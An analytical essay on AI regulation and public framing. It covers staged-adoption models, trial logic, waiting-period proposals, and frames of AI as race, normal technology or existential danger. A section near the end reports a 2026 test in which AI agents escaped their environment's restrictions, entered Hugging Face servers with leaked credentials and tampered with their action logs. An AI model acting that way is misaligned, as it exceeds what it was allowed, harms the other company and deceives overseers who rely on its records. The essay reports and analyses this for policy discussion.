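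*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as very slow to act. But acting early can fail too. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Bad rules are also hard to remove once companies and officials have organised themselves around them. Whether a government should wait therefore depends on what it would learn by waiting and how much damage could happen in the meantime.

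### A model of gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models this problem mathematically. In the model, an economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. Some sectors can then switch back, but others cannot. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

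Society learns as time passes. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance, λ, of striking in each short period, so every quiet year is mild evidence that none is coming. The probability of an eventual disaster, μ, therefore falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch when its gain this year is greater than the expected cost of getting stuck:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)]

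Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are the rates at which they improve. αQₙ is the new technology's output in the sector, and δQₙ is the damage it does each year after a disaster. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The part in square brackets is the total loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is everything the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

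The sectors that could do the least damage should switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 percent initial chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors would be stuck. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year, and society discounts the future at 4 percent. With these numbers, their formula gives the following best rates of adoption.

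| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a disaster | Sectors using a technology that improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Society should start adopting the better technology slightly earlier, because its advantage over the old one shows sooner, but should take longer to extend it to every sector. The spread should be slower because a disaster does more damage if the technology has become more powerful, and because waiting loses relatively little when the benefits keep growing almost as fast as society discounts them. Most of the value is then far in the future, so society can wait a few years and still get nearly all of it, as long as it doesn't adopt too soon and get stuck with the damage.

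This result depends on the assumption that damage grows with the technology's power. When Acemoglu and Lensman keep the damage fixed in an appendix, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. They think many of AI's feared dangers do grow with its abilities. That seems right for cyberattacks and weapons, but less so for a biased hiring tool, which might do less harm as it got better. The 60 years in the table is not a forecast, because the results are very sensitive to the small gap between the 3.8 percent growth rate and the 4 percent discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman based the 3.8 percent on the middle of a published range of forecasts for growth from AI and other automation.

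The assumption about learning matters even more for a transformative system. In the model, twenty years without a disaster are reassuring because a dangerous technology would have had about a 63 percent chance of causing one by then. But if the disaster requires an ability that no AI system has yet, a government would learn almost nothing from any number of disaster-free years with weaker systems.

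### Why one rule for every sector falls short

Companies left to themselves will usually adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the harm they might cause. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media company.

Suppose a social media company and a factory could each gain 10 a year from AI. The company's use has an expected cost to society of 30 a year, of which the company would bear 2. The factory's use has an expected cost of 8, of which it would bear 7. Only the factory's use would benefit society overall. But the company expects a net gain of 8 and the factory only 3, so any equal tax high enough to stop the company would also stop the factory. Separate taxes equal to the expected harm each imposes on others, 28 for the company and 1 for the factory, would stop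 only the company.

Setting a separate tax for every sector takes more knowledge than most governments have. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a *regulatory sandbox*, in which sectors with little potential for harm can use the technology freely and the most dangerous ones have to wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some sandbox is always better than no regulation as long as companies ignore part of the damage. A sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt, which a tax that is the same for every sector can't do, and the two generally work best together.

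A sandbox restricts uses, so it works best when the danger comes from how a sector uses AI. It would protect much less against a model that was dangerous before anyone used it.

### What a trial can reveal

In this model, society learns equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman leave to later work the question of what a government could learn by trying it in a few sectors first. An example with made-up numbers shows what a trial could add.

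Suppose a new technology would bring each of ten sectors a gain of 10 a year, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case each sector using it also loses 200 a year. The expected first-year value is 10 − 20 = −10 per sector, so it is −10 if one sector tries the technology and −100 if all ten adopt it.

If a year of use reveals the truth, society can then either use the technology everywhere or drop it. Society then has a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 a year and a 10 percent chance of gaining nothing, so the expected value from then on is 90 a year, whether it started with one sector or all ten. Trying the technology in one sector first therefore improves the first year by 90 without reducing the value of later years.

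Trials are not always worthwhile, even when they work perfectly. If the chance of harm were 2 percent, immediate adoption everywhere would be worth 60 in the first year and a trial 6, because with a trial nine sectors would wait a year for something that was very probably safe. The two choices break even at a 5 percent chance of harm.

The kind of harm matters as much as its probability.

| If the technology is harmful, the harm | Adopt everywhere: first year | Adopt everywhere: later years | Trial first: first year | Trial first: later years |
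|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when people stop using it | −100 | 90 | −10 | 90 |
| Is permanent, but only in sectors that used it | −100 | −100 | −10 | 71 |
| Is permanent and spreads to all ten sectors | −100 | −100 | −190 | −100 |
| Appears only when all ten sectors use it | −100 | 90 | 10 | −100 once, then 90 |

If the harm is permanent but stays in the trial sector, a trial is even more valuable, because it sacrifices one sector at most. If the harm can spread, the best choice is not to use the technology at all, which has a value of 0. A trial would expose society to the whole danger in return for one sector's gain, and learning the truth afterwards would be useless. An engineered virus could cause harm that spreads, and so could an AI system that copied itself onto computers outside the trial. Publishing an open-weight model is also hard to treat as a trial, since nobody can recall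 the copies.

If a harm appears only at full scale, a trial will go well and the damage will begin after everybody has adopted the technology. In the simulated job market described earlier, many applicants got no interviews because every employer used the same model. A trial at one employer would have looked fine. Adding a few sectors at a time would help if some of the harm appeared when, say, five of the ten had adopted the technology, but not if it appeared all at once.

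Real trials also miss some harmful technologies. In this example, a good result would justify expanding to the other nine sectors the following year only if the trial had a little more than a one-in-two chance of catching a harmful technology.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help in many possible futures, because they expect people to keep disagreeing about which future is coming. In the last part of their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience and reject nonproliferation. Nonproliferation policies limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models.

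Their resilience measures include a free press and fair labour markets, more technical expertise in government, early warning of new dangers, and help for people who defend software and infrastructure. None of this requires a government to know what will go wrong. A hospital that can work without its computers will cope better with a cyberattack, a faulty update or a power cut.

They object to nonproliferation partly because it would be hard to enforce. Many people know how to build powerful models, and it keeps getting cheaper to reach any given level of ability. Restrictions would also leave society dependent on a few suppliers. And if a dangerous model leaked anyway, the people defending against it might have little experience with similar models.

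These are good objections to relying on restrictions alone, but the trial example shows that resilience fails when a harm is permanent and reaches everyone, because society can't recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also counts against their strategy to some extent. A bank may take years to install better defences, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out. A restriction that held for only a year could be worth having if defenders used that year to improve their defences.

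The two strategies conflict most directly over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open releases to make society more resilient, but they acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government could accept that risk if it thinks such a system is unlikely, but if it thinks one is fairly likely, it might do better to keep the most capable models closed for a while and encourage open releases of the rest.

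### Preparing powers in advance

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Their argument has four premises. Transformative AI might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Its military uses will eventually make some government oversight unavoidable. Building an institution that can provide that oversight takes years.

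Most of their proposals would help governments find out what is happening. Companies would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details privately. The burden could be very small. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. Independent auditors would check that companies followed their own safety plans. Federal law would protect employees who reported serious dangers to the government, even if their employer had broken no law. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to deal with those risks.

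Other proposals would let governments act faster. An agency could update the definition of a frontier model without waiting for a new statute. *If-then* rules would take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. A reserve corps of experts from private companies could advise the government in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock call the strategy radical because they think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on it. Even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being useless, they argue, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important invention in history would justify the cost. But if such a small chance of success justifies spending almost any sum, it could also justify slowing AI down a little, which they do not want. They would reply that restrictions can backfire, because authoritarian states would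 continue their research and because AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic. That objection is serious for a long ban but weaker for a delay of a few weeks.

Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They answer that reports, tests and better hiring are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. A government that can force a company to change its model in a real emergency can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Winter and Bullock think the US government appeared to be doing this in its contract dispute with Anthropic.

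I think a bigger problem is that governments can prepare and still not know when to act. The US Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a plan that depends on Congress acting quickly once the danger is clear may not work. If-then rules avoid that delay, but somebody has to choose the trigger in advance. That requires predicting which ability will be dangerous, and Winter and Bullock's main complaint about early regulation is that governments are bad at such predictions. An agency could revise the trigger as it learned more, with some loss of democratic control.

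### Deliberate delay

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing down, since no company or country wants to do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

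In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

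The most novel part was a *waiting period*. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from running out of control. Amodei still opposes stopping AI development, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

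Anthropic also took two steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period for each new frontier model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

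The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week training delay, during which Anthropic's other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid self-improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

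Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence: a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays add up because every new model has to wait, but researchers can keep using the previous, slightly worse model, so they lose much less than their full working time. These results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

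Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but the proposed waiting period would add far less time by Häggström's estimate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where going slightly slower doesn't help much. Häggström supposes that Anthropic's models will reach a critical level after six more generations. Even if all research stopped for 14 days each time, the total delay would be only 84 days.

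How long a delay should be depends on what the time is for. If the main task is to secure computers and run known tests properly, a few weeks could help a good deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work of this kind can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks nobody is close to knowing how to align a superintelligent system, and that finding out will take many years. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland wants it to pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project's plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040.

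The estimate of two to three days is therefore a poor measure of whether Anthropic's training delay was worthwhile. If the company used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could have been valuable even though dangerous capabilities would arrive almost as soon. Outsiders have little way of knowing how the company used the time, though evaluators inside it could find out. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for the next stage of training, as it might have done anyway.

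Delay also has drawbacks. Patients wait longer for new drugs, and a company that slows down alone may lose its influence to a less careful rival. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a large sacrifice for Anthropic even if it hardly slows the field. A law that applied to every US company would spread the burden more fairly but wouldn't solve the problem of foreign competitors.

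A government could also limit the risk directly instead of imposing a fixed wait. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of requiring companies to keep existential risk below 1 percent a month, with outside assessors to enforce the limit. This would let safer companies move faster. But nobody can yet measure such a risk with much confidence. The monthly risks also add up, so a company that took a 1 percent risk every month would have about an 11 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year.

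### Policies that both camps support

Narayanan, Kapoor and the contributors from *AI 2027* disagree about how urgent all this is, but their joint essay in Asterisk includes policies that they would all adopt without waiting to see who is right:

- Fund research on alignment, and develop other ways to control AI that would work even if alignment failed. Meanwhile, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
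- Keep current AI systems from running anything critical on their own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making.
- Require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and have independent auditors test systems both during training and at the end of it. Protect whistleblowers and outside safety researchers.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what AI can do and how it is spreading.
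- Help useful AI products spread through the economy, without pushing AI into everything as fast as possible. Defenders need experience with AI too.
- Watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and make sure that news of capabilities, safety incidents and the rules companies give their models reaches the public quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to provide much of the protection even if alignment remains imperfect. The *AI 2027* contributors agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. They also think it might eventually make sense to give AI important responsibilities, once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe.

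Most of the list overlaps with resilience or with Winter and Bullock's preparations. It does not include a waiting period, a licence for developers or a ban on open models. Both camps wrote it in November 2025 as a list of things to do immediately. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, so they did not have to specify when to slow down.

The two camps are also working together on measurements that could show early which camp's forecast is correct. A legislature could base an if-then rule on one of these measurements, so that a waiting period began automatically if AI research sped up beyond a certain rate. The camps would probably find it easier to agree on that rate before either knew whether AI research would reach it.

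## How public debate frames AI innovation

Policies that specialists agree on can still fail to become law, because legislators have to explain their votes to people who know AI mainly through comparisons. A *frame* is a choice of comparison that makes some facts and remedies prominent. Describing AI as a race makes a country's lead over its rivals seem most important and slowing down look like losing, while comparing it to electricity puts more emphasis on how many firms know how to use it.

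The name "artificial intelligence" began partly as branding. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) recounts that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose it in 1955 for a proposed summer workshop, largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, then the dominant approach. Sinha argues that people have measured computers against human minds ever since, and that this comparison misdirects public concern and the law.

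### A breakthrough that someone wins

In a September 2026 speech to the United Nations General Assembly, President Trump said that the US government would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026). *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes his complaint that "artificial" "makes it sound fake". Trump also told the assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

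Trump has called AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", a view of its impact shared by people who expect a transformative system. But he concluded that the government should not "stifle" AI's growth, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, and said US law enforcement could rein in the industry if necessary.

Trump now uses "superintelligence" for programs that sort CVs as well as for AI far beyond human ability. Voters might therefore mistake a bill to restrict superintelligence for a bill to restrict all AI.

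The race frame assumes that whoever makes the breakthrough first will keep the advantage. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) explains that if AI began improving itself, the first country to reach that point might gain a lasting lead in wealth and power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI reaching self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent. The frame therefore makes most sense if a transformative system is coming, but racing would also be most dangerous then, and being first would be worth little if the winner couldn't control the system.

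Talk of a race also makes it easy to forget the alternatives. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the same assembly that countries could compete, cooperate or slow down, and said he preferred cooperation.

Trump dismissed the warnings about AI by saying that the same people had predicted everyone would die of global warming within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind said the world was about 12 years from a lasting breach of an agreed limit on warming, not that everyone would die. Even if climate forecasts had failed, that would be weak evidence against the warnings about AI.

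Trump's tone has since softened. In early November 2026, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The race with China still limits how strict those guardrails can be.

### A technology that spreads

In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" to oppose the idea that AI is exceptional, something like a separate species. They expect society to shape AI's effects as people put it to use, so they favour sector-specific rules, help with adoption, and resilience.

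Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, apparently because readers thought "normal" meant that AI would stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed what they were arguing against.

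Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. In the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a reader doubts that anything so strange should be called normal. A commenter replies that many narrow programs could advise a chief executive without any of them being an AGI. Both could be right, since individually unremarkable technologies can together change a society completely.

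Normal technologies can do a great deal of harm, so calling AI "normal" does not mean it is harmless. Thompson notes that new technologies normally create financial bubbles and powerful monopolies, eliminate some jobs, and go through a period of unsafe use before regulation catches up, as coal mining and meatpacking did.

The education writer Audrey Watters objects to the comparison itself. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she argues that predictions of doom and talk of normality both encourage people to surrender to something inevitable. Calling AI the latest step in a long line of technologies suggests that technology can develop in only one direction, when companies, armed forces and governments have chosen much of that direction. This is a useful warning about how people may hear the word "normal", but it is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly reject the idea that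 technology determines its own effects. A more serious weakness of their frame is that it encourages governments to wait for evidence from use, which may come too late if a model is dangerous before anyone uses it.

### National power and "AI Plus"

Narayanan and Kapoor credit the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as an influence. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, which takes decades and depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. He disputes the theory that they rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before rivals catch up.

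In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries. A century later, Japan excelled at making consumer electronics and memory chips, yet it did not overtake the United States, which was better at putting computers to use.

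If AI follows this pattern, a country could build the best model and still lose to one with better technical colleges. A six-month lead would matter little in a process that takes thirty years. But Ding's theory rests on only a few industrial revolutions, and none of their technologies could do research. A system that could train itself, redesign factories and advise every firm might reduce the need for engineers, on which Ding's theory depends. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the commentator dkalish adds that people who focus on diffusion may overlook international competition and spying on AI laboratories.

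China has made diffusion an explicit goal. In August 2025, its State Council published the main plan for the "AI Plus" programme, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for adoption of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The programme addresses a weakness Ding had identified earlier, when he argued that China was much better at producing new technologies than at spreading them.

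The White House called its own plan, published a month earlier, *Winning the Race*. The contrast with China is less simple than that title suggests. The American plan also identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck and proposes regulatory sandboxes to speed it up, while China produces the best open-weight models. The two governments differ mainly in emphasis and in how they describe success.

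China's adoption targets could also mislead. A factory that opens an AI program once a month might count as an adopter, and local officials who have to reach 70 percent would have an incentive to count it. Ding's theory is about technology that makes an economy more productive, so a better test would be whether the factory had reorganised its work.

### An autonomous danger

Less than an hour before Trump spoke, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the assembly that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Some people who build AI are even more alarmed. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey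 Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

People who use this frame tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will also become powerful, whatever its owners intend. They favour research on alignment, close scrutiny of AI laboratories and sometimes slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both called for more regulation and slower development.

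The phrase "killer robots" confuses two dangers, autonomous weapons and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Armies choose to buy and use autonomous weapons, which can run on quite ordinary programs. Governments could ban these weapons without settling whether superintelligence is possible. A system that escapes control is dangerous for a different reason, and a weapons treaty might do nothing to prevent it.

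Frightening stories can also make practical measures hard to see. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies, complains that scenarios about rogue AI designing a supervirus express fear without pointing to realistic policies. Butterick still considers part of the scenario plausible, namely that AI could hack its way out of its container.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticised both UN speeches. Hoffmann told Borenstein that one turned the issue into a science-fiction film and the other into a non-issue, and that both pushed people to "pick a team". Hoffmann would rather debate which mechanisms keep powerful systems under control.

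### A story the industry tells about itself

Some critics think AI companies' warnings mostly serve the companies. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) called the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". O'Sullivan argues that company leaders make themselves seem indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they understand, and notes that forecasts have long put human-level AI a couple of decades away or less, close enough to attract investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to workers under algorithmic surveillance or families who live near polluting data centres.

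O'Sullivan also argues that governments have followed the companies' lead. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned discrimination and labour, but it placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. European law gives this argument some support, because its duties for powerful models took effect before those for hiring software. However, late technical standards partly explain this timing, and the EU has banned several harmful uses. The superintelligence forecasts also look less speculative than they did in 2025, now that AI has solved major open problems in mathematics.

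Suspicion of AI companies leads people to very different policies. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI czar and still advises the president, told AI companies in September that they could slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants product liability, rather than government approvals, to discipline the industry. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to oppose regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

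When Amodei set out a plan in November for outside testing and waiting periods, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. One way to check for it is to see who could afford to comply. If a yearly audit cost $10 million, it would take 0.1 percent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that spends $50 million. A rule that applied to both would protect the larger company from the smaller. The audits in the FRONTIER Act would not, because the bill exempts smaller developers. Large companies could still capture the system in other ways, such as by supplying the experts who write the standards.

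Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down, although a company that slows down alone may lose customers. Liability works well for faulty hiring tools because the company can compensate the applicants. It works much less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and nobody could collect compensation after human extinction.

### Taking the warnings at face value

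A company can profit from a warning about AI whether or not the warning is true. Many people who have warned about AI also had little to gain from doing so. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before companies were selling AI chatbots. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

Ball answers that the people who make a technology are not always the best judges of what it will do to society, and that journalists rarely asked what Coxon and Hubinger's claims were based on. That is a fair criticism of the coverage. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on wars, pandemics or how institutions respond. Hubinger's 10 percent figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past extinctions.

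A government may have to act on such judgements anyway. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper, criticises a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The paper relies on the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle justifies investigating the warnings, including those from interested parties, but not adopting whatever remedy those parties propose.

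### One break-in, described four ways

How an event is framed can change what people think happened. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got around the restrictions of their environment. They used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs of their actions.

| Frame | What the break-in seems to be | Likely response | What people may overlook |
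|---|---|---|---|
| A race | Proof that US models are powerful | Protect them from spies and keep building | Whether the winner could control them |
| A technology that spreads | A failure of computer security | Replace the credentials and improve the barriers | Whether a better model would get past those too |
| An autonomous danger | AI escaping human control | Delay or restrict development | The people who designed the test and leaked the credentials |
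| The industry's story | A company's negligence, or publicity for its product | Hold OpenAI responsible | Whether the agents' behaviour is a new kind of danger |

Sinha objects to phrases such as "rogue agency" in reports of the incident. Kendall-Taylor (2026) argues in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that if people imagine the agents as characters with motives, they think about keeping them out or punishing them, and forget to regulate the companies. Plainer language would help, but the incident would still be almost as alarming, because the agents got into another company's servers and altered the evidence, whether or not they had anything like a motive.

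### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) worried that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 9,300 people from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom.

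Each experiment divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

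The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
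| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the only result here that suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third study, which was larger and asked people to rate every statement rather than one random statement from each category, did not find the same fall. Judging by the reported p-value, however, the true effect in that study could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely but do not rule out a small one. In every group in the third study, people considered AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

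*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as refuting the distraction claim and suggests assuming that such claims are generally false. This goes further than the experiments support. They measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the rise in concern could come from reading about AI, whatever the headlines said.

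In a newer study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people to see which made them want to act. They concluded that concern rises when the message is about harms close to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see themselves in the story. The researchers mostly work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in finding an effective message. Their conclusion is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a headline can make people take extinction more seriously without making them call their representative.

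Kendall-Taylor, whose FrameWorks Institute has studied American attitudes to AI since 2022, thinks the greater problem is talk of inevitability. Senator Chris Van Hollen compared the Senate to a glacier beside a rushing stream to argue that AI's risks were urgent, but listeners might conclude that regulation was hopeless. Kendall-Taylor recommends reminding people that humans make these products and legislators can control them. That advice is awkward for a senator who believes, with some reason, that Congress is too slow, and the article gives no figures for how well it works.

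None of these studies tested legislators. Survey participants can worry about extinction and biased hiring at the same time, but a legislative committee with time for only one bill has to choose which to address. Lobbyists, party leaders and donors also influence that choice. To find out whether concern about catastrophe draws political attention away from present harms, researchers would have to compare hearings, bills and enforcement budgets before and after surges in that concern, and account for other changes over the same period.

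They would also have to examine the trade-offs in each bill. The Senate's September draft, for example, combined federal power over unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. If states lost their rules on chatbots or hiring in exchange for protection against catastrophe, people would have less protection from present harms even if they were just as worried about those harms as before.
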